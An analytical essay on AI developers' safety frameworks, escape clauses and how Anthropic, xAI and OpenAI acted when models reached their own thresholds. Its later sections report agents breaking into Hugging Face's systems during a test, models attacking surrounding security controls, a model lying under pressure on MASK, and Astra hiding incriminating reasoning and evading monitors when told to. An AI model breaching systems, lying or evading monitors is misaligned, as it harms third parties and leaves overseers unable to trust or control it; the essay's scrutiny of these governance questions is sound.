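Anthropic's first policy set a minimum while the details were still uncertain. The company promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, and to pause if its ability to scale up models outran its ability to comply. It expected the ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company reports that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible and that it activated the safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after the first policy. By then it had replaced much of the detailed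 list of controls with more general requirements. This is evidence that a developer can set a minimum one level ahead, but much weaker evidence that it can set one for superintelligence.

In 2023, Anthropic's triggers for ASL-3 included early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help, measured as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A year later, Anthropic decided that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. A defender of discretion needs to point to cases like this, in which the company thought its own rule had required too much.

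In the same document, Anthropic declined to set a threshold for cyberattacks. It reasoned that evidence might later show the stricter standard to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. That kind of reason does count against a minimum. Less than two years later, OpenAI paused work on Astra because of its cyber abilities. That doesn't prove Anthropic was wrong in 2024, but it now seems less likely that no safeguards will be needed.

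The bias may also grow with the stakes. The closer a company gets to superintelligence, the more it could lose from a month's delay, especially with rivals close behind. If b rises from 2 to 4 in the original example, the loss is 16 under discretion, still 9 under the rule, and 8 under the floor of 7. If uncertainty grows just as fast as the bias, the comparison doesn't change. Nobody has measured either quantity for an AI developer, and high uncertainty alone doesn't show that a fixed rule is worse, because the size of the bias matters too.

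The model also treats too much and too little safety as equally bad, which is hard to accept when the harm is a catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, argues that developers should err on the side of caution because so little is known. Suppose a shortfall is four times as bad as an overshoot of the same size. If the right level of safety is 7 or 13 and b = 2, discretion now has a loss of 4 × 4 = 16. The best fixed rule moves up from 10 to 11.8 and has a loss of 14.4. The rule is now better than discretion, although discretion was much better at the start with the same uncertainty and bias. A floor of 7 does better than both, with a loss of 8.

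### A small real case

In October 2024, when Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy, it had to decide whether its own rules were bad. The company had finished a round of tests three days late and had fallen short of the policy's text in three other ways.

- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, and one reading of the policy required it to amend the text before doing so.
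- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to make sure that warnings came while models were still well short of a dangerous level.

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said that its lapses in following the earlier policy had all posed minimal risk, that its models were still far enough from the thresholds, and that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Outsiders could think the changes that followed fixed bad rules or conveniently loosened them.

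Anthropic's buffer requirement looks like a bad rule because it was beyond the science of the time. Anthropic said that its techniques did not let it confidently predict how large the margin was, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. A company can't keep a promise to maintain a margin that it can't measure, and can only persuade itself that it has. Such a rule can distort how a company judges risk, a complaint that came up again when Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

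The new policy asks for informal estimates instead of a number nobody could check. The company also has a general duty to show that a model is well short of a threshold, and if it can't, it must treat the model as over the threshold. In principle this is stricter, although the company itself judges whether it has shown enough.

Anthropic's decision to lengthen the testing interval from three months to six is harder to judge. Its complaint about rushed tests is plausible, and its staff would know this better than outsiders. The company also says it used the three extra days to improve the tests. But a one-week grace period would have covered the three-day delay without doubling the interval.

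The two numbers depend on each other, because a company that tests less often needs a larger margin. In the 2024 policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that the effective scale of the best models had been growing 35-fold a year, counting improvements made after training. At that rate, effective scale grows about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. A company with a true sixfold margin would still have a margin of about 2.5-fold if it tested again after three months, but almost none if it waited six. Anthropic lengthened the interval and dropped the fixed margin in the same revision, though it also requires full testing whenever a model's performance improves as much as a fourfold increase in computing power would improve it.

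After three of the four lapses, Anthropic changed the text so that the same conduct would be acceptable in future. For the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly promised to do better by tracking the gaps. A company looking for convenience would behave this way, but so would one whose first draft was poor, because it would break its worst rules most often. The Federation of American Scientists had warned that vague thresholds leave room that a developer has an incentive to exploit, while precise ones can become a formality and soon go out of date. It had praised Anthropic's autonomy tests for their clearly defined tasks, but Anthropic had replaced those tasks by October.

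Changes to the rules that Anthropic was not breaking are better evidence of why it revised its commitments, because it had no lapse to excuse there. It made some of these rules stricter, adding a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research and promising an outside review of its compliance with the main procedures about once a year. It also removed a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers, because those models had not reached a dangerous level. Changes in both directions fit a company learning from a bad draft better than one simply loosening its rules.

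On balance, the company was right to remove the buffer. Lengthening the interval was defensible, but the new interval was longer than the lapse required. Neither change mattered much. Nothing in the review suggests that the old rules were delaying a release, so b was probably small, and the company had little to gain from the changes beyond saving staff time.

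## How do escape clauses work, and what does OpenAI's say?

Anthropic missed its testing deadline in 2024 and then changed the rule. It could have written an exception into the rule from the start, such as a week's grace period. Economists have studied such escape clauses in central banking and trade treaties. Their main finding is that an escape clause protects a promise only if whoever uses it loses something by doing so.

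### Why leaving the rule has to cost something

In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1989) considered a central bank that follows a simple rule in normal times and overrides it after an unusually large shock. The rule keeps people's expectations steady, and the override avoids the damage that a rigid rule would do in a crisis. But a bank that gains from surprise inflation has an incentive to treat every year as a crisis, so the penalty for overriding the rule has to be large enough to deter the bank in normal times.

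Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, applied the idea to a government and its central banker. The government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a cost. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the cost, so the banker acts independently. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker avoids being overruled by giving the government enough of what it wants. The clause therefore affects policy even if the government never uses it.

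An example with invented numbers shows how much the cost matters. As in the earlier model of safeguards, the loss is the square of the distance from the right level, and the person deciding always wants 2 less than the right level. Suppose the rule requires a level of 10, which is right in nine years out of ten. In the tenth year, an emergency lowers the right level to 4, perhaps because a rival has released an unprotected model that makes most of the developer's safeguards pointless.

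In an ordinary year the person deciding would prefer 8, so by their own reckoning, keeping the rule loses (10 − 8)² = 4. In an emergency they would prefer 2, and keeping the rule loses (10 − 2)² = 64. They use the clause whenever doing so would lose them less than keeping the rule.

| Cost of using the clause | Ordinary year | Emergency | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | Keeps 10, loss 0 | Keeps 10, loss 36 | 3.6 |
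| 0 | Chooses 8, loss 4 | Chooses 2, loss 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Keeps 10, loss 0 | Chooses 2, loss 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.9 |
| 70 | Keeps 10, loss 0 | Keeps 10, loss 36 | 3.6 |

If using an escape clause carries no penalty, the clause is the same as discretion, which in this example is worse than a rule with no escape clause. A very large penalty makes it the same as a rigid rule. Any penalty between 4 and 64 makes the person keep the rule in ordinary years and leave it in emergencies. They still go too far in an emergency, choosing 2 when 4 is right. If the clause also set a floor of 4, the average loss would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

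Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, found much the same for trade treaties. Governments sign these without knowing how hard their industries will later press for protection. An escape clause lets a government protect an industry for a while and then return to the treaty. Without one, a government under heavy pressure might cheat or leave, and some governments would never sign. If using the clause carried no penalty, governments would use it under the slightest pressure and the treaty would bind nobody. Accepting the penalty also reassures the other members, because a government that meant to abandon the treaty would have little reason to accept it. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that most large economies followed after the Second World War, a country that used the main escape clause could face matching trade restrictions from the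 exporting countries it had hurt.

Three tests for an AI developer's escape clause follow from this work.

- **Can others observe the trigger?** If only the developer can tell whether the emergency is real, it can declare one whenever the rule is inconvenient.
- **Who decides that the trigger has occurred?** A decider who gains from loosening the rule will see emergencies too often.
- **What does using the clause cost?** The cost has to be more than the developer would gain by using the clause in ordinary times.

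A clause that is weak on one test can still work if it is strong on another. In the example, an honest outsider who could see the right level and allowed the exception only in real emergencies would bring the average loss down to 0.4, even if there were no penalty for using the clause. A clause that lets the developer decide depends much more on that penalty.

### What OpenAI's clause allows

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in a short section of the Preparedness Framework on marginal risk. The clause applies when another developer has a system with High or Critical ability in an area OpenAI tracks and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less good. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*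 (2025), lists four conditions for lowering safeguards.

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI's framework requires confirmation to trigger the escape clause, then sets three "only if" conditions. OpenAI also promises to share information supporting its claim to be more protective than the other developer.

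Two differences in wording matter more. The announcement applies when a rival "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework applies when a rival might "develop or release" one, so a system that a rival had built but never released could be enough. The announcement also requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk has changed, while the framework requires it to confirm that "such a scenario has occurred", which could mean merely that the rival's system exists without comparable safeguards.

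The clause has no time limit and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. OpenAI doesn't have to name the rival or announce the change before it takes effect.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, took the new version to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The text supports this, since the clause covers both risk levels. But OpenAI would still have to meet the other conditions, and the one on overall risk could be strict.

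### When does a rival's carelessness make safeguards pointless?

Suppose 100 groups want an AI model's help with an attack, and 60 of them can get it from a rival's unprotected model. If OpenAI's safeguards stop everyone, only those 60 groups get help. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards so that they stop only 70% of attempts, 12 of the other 40 groups also get help, and the total rises to 72. That 20% increase looks meaningful. If all 100 groups could already use the rival's model, loosening the safeguards would not raise the total.

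In both cases, OpenAI's safeguards are still more protective than the rival's, which stop nobody. So the promise to stay more protective can be very weak when the rival has done almost nothing. It sets a minimum level of safeguards, but the least careful developer determines that level. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk.

That condition is much harder to meet for accidents. A second unprotected model may give an attacker no more help than the first, but each company's model adds its own chance of breaking out and doing damage. If two companies' models each had a 2% chance a year of causing a severe accident, independently of each other, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.98², or almost 4%. A rival's carelessness would therefore hardly ever justify OpenAI in loosening its protections against its own model's misbehaviour. The clause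 doesn't distinguish misuse from accidents, although OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cyber ability have to cover both.

### How the clause does on the three tests

Outsiders can observe only part of the trigger. When a rival releases a model, they can test what it can do and try to get past its filters. They can't easily see how well the rival protects the model from theft or how it monitors its models internally. An unreleased model is even harder to assess, and OpenAI might be relying on leaks or private information that it couldn't publish.

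The conditions are also hard to check. OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk or say how to compare two companies' safeguards. One company might have better filters and the other better security, and each could sincerely believe its safeguards were more protective. A company well ahead of its rivals could also invoke the clause by pointing to a careless developer whose model had just crossed the High threshold, even though the leading company's model was far more capable. The condition on overall risk should rule this out, but outsiders would need OpenAI's private test results to be sure.

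OpenAI itself decides whether the trigger has occurred. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and under the framework's general procedure the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, which is a real check, but no outsider has to agree. The executives who would gain from a faster release therefore also decide whether to use the clause, whereas in Lohmann's model the banker and the government have different aims and some power over each other.

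To use the clause, OpenAI has to make a public acknowledgement and provide some supporting evidence. This could harm the company if staff resigned, customers left or legislators took notice. It could also do little harm, because the announcement would mostly be about another company's recklessness. A developer can say "our rival has made the world more dangerous and we are still safer than they are" without much embarrassment. Unlike a country using the GATT clause, OpenAI wouldn't face any penalty set in advance.

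Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's safeguard decisions outside the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, it must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards. The framework doesn't specify how much weight this should carry, and the clause's four conditions don't apply. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without announcing an adjustment.

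The framework limits this in two ways. First, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive context, although it may redact or summarise. Second, some thresholds use a fixed baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, OpenAI measures High ability against the tools available in 2021, so rivals' newer models can't make its model count as less dangerous on that measure.

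### The race to the bottom and the case for admitting it

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw the clause as a sign of such a race. He thought competitive pressure, rather than safety, governed the company's decisions, and that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone".

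In economic terms, critics object that the clause is too easy to use. If the penalty for using it is smaller than what OpenAI would gain in an ordinary year, the company will conclude that its rivals are careless whenever it wants to move faster. If several developers have similar clauses, one company's loosening could also trigger another's. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals is meant to prevent this, but it would slow a race rather than stop it, since each company could loosen a little less than the one before.

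The defence of escape clauses is that a company under enough pressure will depart from its rules anyway, and an announced exception is better than a secret one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes roughly this view. It doubts that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rivals. But it welcomes the promise to announce exceptions publicly and share evidence, and suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

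Critics want the clause to cost more, while defenders like it because it lowers the cost of honesty. These positions seem to conflict, but the earlier example can accommodate both. Suppose the company can also break the rule in secret, with a 25% chance of being found out and a penalty of 40 if it is. The expected cost of secrecy is 10. In an ordinary year, when the company would gain only 4 by leaving the rule, it does neither. In an emergency it will leave the rule either way, and it will use the clause openly only if that costs less than 10. The cost of the clause therefore has to be between 4 and 10, rather than between 4 and 64. A lower cost of secrecy would narrow the range further. If secrecy cost less than 4, no cost for the clause would both deter the company from leaving the rule in ordinary years and keep it honest in emergencies.

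OpenAI's record suggests that it has faced few consequences for quietly departing from its safety commitments. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework's first version promised independent third-party audits of test results. It also promised dangerous-capability tests on models fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular misuse. The company ignored both promises.

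Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the 2025 version for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. His complaint was not about the clause on competitors and, if anything, helps the defenders' case, because OpenAI did not explain the change he objected to. The framework's change log lists the new approach to marginal risk but not the dropped tests.

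The best response to the critics is probably to make secrecy harder to maintain, for example through outside audits or protection for staff who report breaches, and then to make the clause stricter. Without those measures, a stricter clause could just lead to fewer announcements.

Williams and Freund point out another problem in their discussion of Anthropic's former clause. A company that can go ahead only by showing that it adds little risk has a motive to argue that the added risk is small even when it isn't. Their warning applies equally to OpenAI's condition on overall risk. Public acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because the company could announce the adjustment and still be wrong about its effect. Someone outside the company would have to check its risk estimate.

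### Has OpenAI used it?

By early December 2026 OpenAI had not announced any use of the clause. Its decisions about Astra in August and September were an obvious occasion to use it, since the model had put the company's release plans in conflict with its own threshold. OpenAI slowed the work down and strengthened its safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold and justified releasing it under the ordinary standard, on the grounds that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It didn't mention rivals' models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, when it released the model.

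Because the clause requires a public acknowledgement, silence should mean that OpenAI hasn't used it. This assumes that OpenAI keeps its word, and the Safety Advisory Group may still have considered rivals' models in its ordinary reviews. Still, OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to look for an exception and chose to delay parts of the project. This is some evidence against Marcus's view that competition decides everything, though we can't tell from a single case how the company would behave if it were falling behind.

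The clause may now be less useful to OpenAI than it was in 2025. In its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. This rule has no exception for competitors' actions. OpenAI has room to interpret "acceptable", but announcing that it had loosened its safeguards because of a rival would invite regulators to ask whether it still complied with the framework.

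### Other developers' exceptions

When METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested a clause that would be harder to invoke. A developer that went ahead because of a rival would have to say that its own continued building of more capable models was no longer safe. This is much harder to say than OpenAI's version because the company would be admitting that its own work is unsafe, not accusing a rival. Staff, investors and governments would probably want to know why it was continuing. Outsiders would also learn the most important fact, that a developer believes the situation has become dangerous. The drawback is that a company might avoid the clause because the admission would be so damaging, and either stop work, as METR would presumably prefer, or continue without saying anything.

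Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow escape clause that ordinary competition would not have triggered. Williams and Freund explain that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and only if AI would help with the defence. The policy also called for consulting governments and making the case publicly as far as possible.

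In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with a much broader footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent measures. This trigger is harder to verify than OpenAI's because it can depend on a forecast about a rival. But using it required more of Anthropic, which would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The acknowledgement is fairly similar to METR's confession.

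Many readers missed the footnote or gave it little weight. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression. An escape clause can't work if few people know about it, because people form their expectations from the rule alone and feel cheated when they learn of the exception. OpenAI put its clause in the main text and mentioned it in the announcement, which is one reason the clause drew so much criticism immediately.

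Other companies have made their promises conditional without an escape clause in the economists' sense. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. This condition applies to the whole framework and doesn't require a specific event to trigger it.

Meta's framework from the same month built the comparison with rivals into its most serious threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta describes. If a rival's model already enables the scenario, Meta's model may not cross the threshold, in which case Meta needs no escape clause. xAI's exception, from August 2025, doesn't depend on what rivals have done. It allows for cases in which the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a particular test shows,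 for example if a model with dangerous cyber abilities would help defenders more than attackers.

| Document | What loosens the requirement | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | A rival's conduct | Say that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency" | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including its own, and press for regulation |
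| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field do not adopt similar protocols | No cost attached |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model does not "uniquely enable" the harm | Nothing, since the model is below the threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Acknowledge the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective |
| xAI, August 2025 | Expected benefits outweigh the measured risk | No cost attached |
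| Anthropic, February 2026 | Some strict safeguards are only recommendations for the whole industry | Get approval from the board and the Trust if its decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk |

OpenAI's clause is better than the 2025 wording at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because people can tell when OpenAI has used it. METR's proposal and Anthropic's 2024 footnote required an admission that would be harder for a company to make, and the 2023 emergency clause was the hardest to trigger. None of the company clauses let an outsider decide.

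Anthropic removed its 2024 footnote when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, having never used it. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with modest requirements and will adopt stricter ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can do so at comparable cost. This works like an escape clause in reverse, triggered by a rival's stronger safeguards. A developer has much less reason to exaggerate those safeguards than to exaggerate a rival's carelessness, though it does have a reason to overlook them.

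## What did developers do when their own thresholds were reached?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each had a model that crossed, or might have crossed, a limit in the company's own published framework. All three companies released their models. Anthropic released its model with the protections it had promised, but it had narrowed one of them eight days earlier. xAI argued that its limit did not apply. OpenAI held back part of its work for several weeks, strengthened its safeguards and then judged them good enough.

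### Anthropic narrows a standard and then meets it

Anthropic had promised to upgrade to its ASL-3 safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds. These safeguards consist of a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy).

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with both sets of protections. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Since October 2024 its policy had required it to act in such cases without waiting for proof.

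Version 2.2 of the policy had taken effect on 14 May. Until then, the only insiders that Anthropic explicitly excluded from the security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Suppose a skilled engineer with access to the weights decides to sell a copy, with no government involved. On a literal reading, the standard covered this person on 13 May but not on 14 May. The same is true of a less skilled employee recruited by a foreign government.

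Anthropic called the revision minor, and in practice it may have been. Its non-binding plans for ASL-3 security, published in October 2024, included several measures against insiders, such as requiring more than one person's approval for access to the weights and splitting up access so that no single employee could reach everything. The company could have kept all of these after changing the footnote. But it gave up the claim that its measures would be enough to stop a skilled insider.

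Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what would have happened under the old wording. The company might have met the old requirement anyway, in which case the revision was unnecessary. It might also have delayed Claude Opus 4, or released the model in breach of its policy. Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its short summary of it.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was avoiding the standard or correcting a poor one. A company might weaken a standard just before it applied, but that is also when it would probably notice that the standard was poorly written, because its staff would have to certify that they had met it. Anthropic had also strengthened its policy six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and promising to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

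Anthropic therefore revised its promise and then kept the revised version. The threshold forced the company to act on a date it would not otherwise have chosen. But unlike the saver in the model by Amador and colleagues, Anthropic could change its minimum, and it did so a week before having to meet it. The change was small, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked.

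### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a much more precise rule. It used MASK, a test that first finds out what a model takes to be true, then puts it under pressure to say something else and counts how often it lies. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test.

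One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which scored 71.9%. The company justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance would move a score near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, and this model was almost 22 points over the limit. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but a score just below the limit has to be the rate of lying.) If this test also had 1,000 questions, 49% is too close to 50% to show that the model was under the limit.

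Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken promises, and does not mention any exemption for coding models in xAI's framework. If the framework had no such exemption, the release was a breach. If xAI had limited the rule to general-purpose assistants, it kept its promise, but the promise was much weaker than it looked. xAI could have used the framework's broad exception for releases whose expected benefits outweigh the measured risk. According to Gallagher, it instead cited the model's purpose.

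xAI's argument has some merit, because MASK mostly concerns what a model tells people under pressure, and a programmer can check code by running it. But a coding model that works through long tasks by itself also reports on what it has done, such as whether the tests passed and which files it changed. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is greater when it acts by itself, which would make honesty more important in a coding model. A year later, OpenAI cited inaccurate reporting of this kind as one reason for cancelling a release.

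xAI seems unlikely to have learned anything in a week that would change its mind about the limit. The model was probably almost finished when the company published its framework, so xAI could have included a coding exemption, and outsiders could have objected to it before the release. We don't know whether xAI would have held back a general-purpose assistant with the same score, which is the only test of whether it took the limit seriously.

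The precise threshold made the problem easy to see, because anyone could compare 71.9 with 50, whereas it takes some effort to work out what Anthropic's footnote did. But the threshold did not stop the release, because the company decided which models it applied to, and this is the main weakness of precise rules. A sharp limit also gives a developer no reason to improve a model from 49% to 20%.

### Other disputes about what a rule covers

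OpenAI had a similar argument in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, also a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods.

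The critics have the better reading of the framework's table of thresholds, because the column listing the required safeguards does not make long-range autonomy a condition. The opposing reading has some basis, since the column describing the risks of High cyber ability does mention long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an allegation, which OpenAI denied, that the release had broken the law as well as the company's promise.

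Google's dispute was over its promise to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the model it was supposedly based on. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, then added that it had run further safety tests.

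A fixed rule can still leave room for discretion over questions such as whether a model is "covered." A developer that decides a model is not covered can avoid a requirement without revising it or citing an exception, and may sincerely believe that it has kept its commitment.

### OpenAI's Astra reaches the Critical level

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing, and it told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

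The rule that applied was unfinished because OpenAI had not written the standards that its promised halt depended on. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Sixteen months later, the framework had not changed, and one of its models might have reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its security controls with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of Astra's weights. It then paused only the work on the model that did not yet meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

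Whether this kept the promise depends on how one reads it.

- If only a formal finding counts as reaching the threshold, OpenAI did not owe a halt in August, because it made that finding on 1 September. It still owed extra safeguards during development, which it had also promised for models that it forecast would reach Critical.
- If "cannot rule out" is enough, OpenAI owed a halt until it had specified its standards. It published a list of stronger controls within a day, so if that list counts, the halt could have lasted a few hours.
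- If a list of controls is not a standard, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until the standard was ready. On 18 August OpenAI was still describing security requirements that it had "defined and started implementing", while some Astra training went on. On this reading it broke part of its promise.

The second reading fits the wording best, but it makes the promise nearly empty, since a company can write a list overnight. OpenAI did considerably more than write a list, so it is most reasonable to say that it kept the promise in substance.

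On 18 August OpenAI also said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

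OpenAI will still need extra computing power for monitoring after the pause. It now has automated detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If a serious alert comes in and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) of the work it covers. A team with 120 units of computing power for monitored work could use 100 for the work itself and would need the other 20 for monitoring, so it would get about 17% less done.

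### How much of this did the threshold cause?

Astra was not the only reason for the slowdown. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI cited both Astra and the breach as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause specifically to the breach.

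| Step | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Stopping frontier models in research systems from running code or using internet tools, until OpenAI had checked each type of work | Hugging Face breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face breach |
| Strictest security controls for Astra, and a pause on work that fell short | Possible Critical ability |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, not only in training and tests | Possible Critical ability |
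| Largest training run on hold until 28 August | Both |

So the threshold probably had little to do with the two-week pause, the best-known part of the slowdown. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but any company would rather people think it had planned its safeguards than that a break-in had forced it to add them.

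The breach also revealed a gap in the framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model below that level. The capability threshold did not protect Hugging Face from a less capable model in a badly contained test. OpenAI's monitoring also did not then cover all research work in which models could use tools.

We can't know what OpenAI would have done without the August breach. The finding about Astra might have led to much milder controls, because the company would not have just seen what its agents could do. The breach alone would probably have led to most of the new security work even if OpenAI had had no framework, though perhaps not to a public statement about Astra within a day. The strongest evidence that the threshold mattered is the extra monitoring, which OpenAI says it added once it had determined that Astra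 might be Critical.

OpenAI would probably have lost less time if it had written the Critical standards in 2025. Most of the controls it announced on 7 August are ordinary security measures, such as isolation, limits on network access and encryption, which it could have proposed before seeing Astra. The company then spent weeks moving existing work to systems that met the new requirements. It could not have foreseen every detail, but it could have set a minimum one level ahead, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, and started the move earlier.

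### From Critical to release in four weeks

On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model.

OpenAI reported that Astra had built an attack that let a file opened in a browser run commands on the computer, and had combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results are alarming, but they cover only a few kinds of software, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. The rating therefore took judgment, and OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious option.

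OpenAI's judgment about the safeguards is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in cyber tests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

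Zero failures is a good result, but how much it reassures depends on the number and variety of the tests. A model that made no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3% in the same conditions. On 9 September OpenAI revised its report on Astra to explain how this test related to the model's training and to the breach, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

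The monitoring also has a weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI considered Astra better behaved overall and less likely to break security restrictions, but the company was relying partly on monitors that had become less dependable while the model had become more dangerous.

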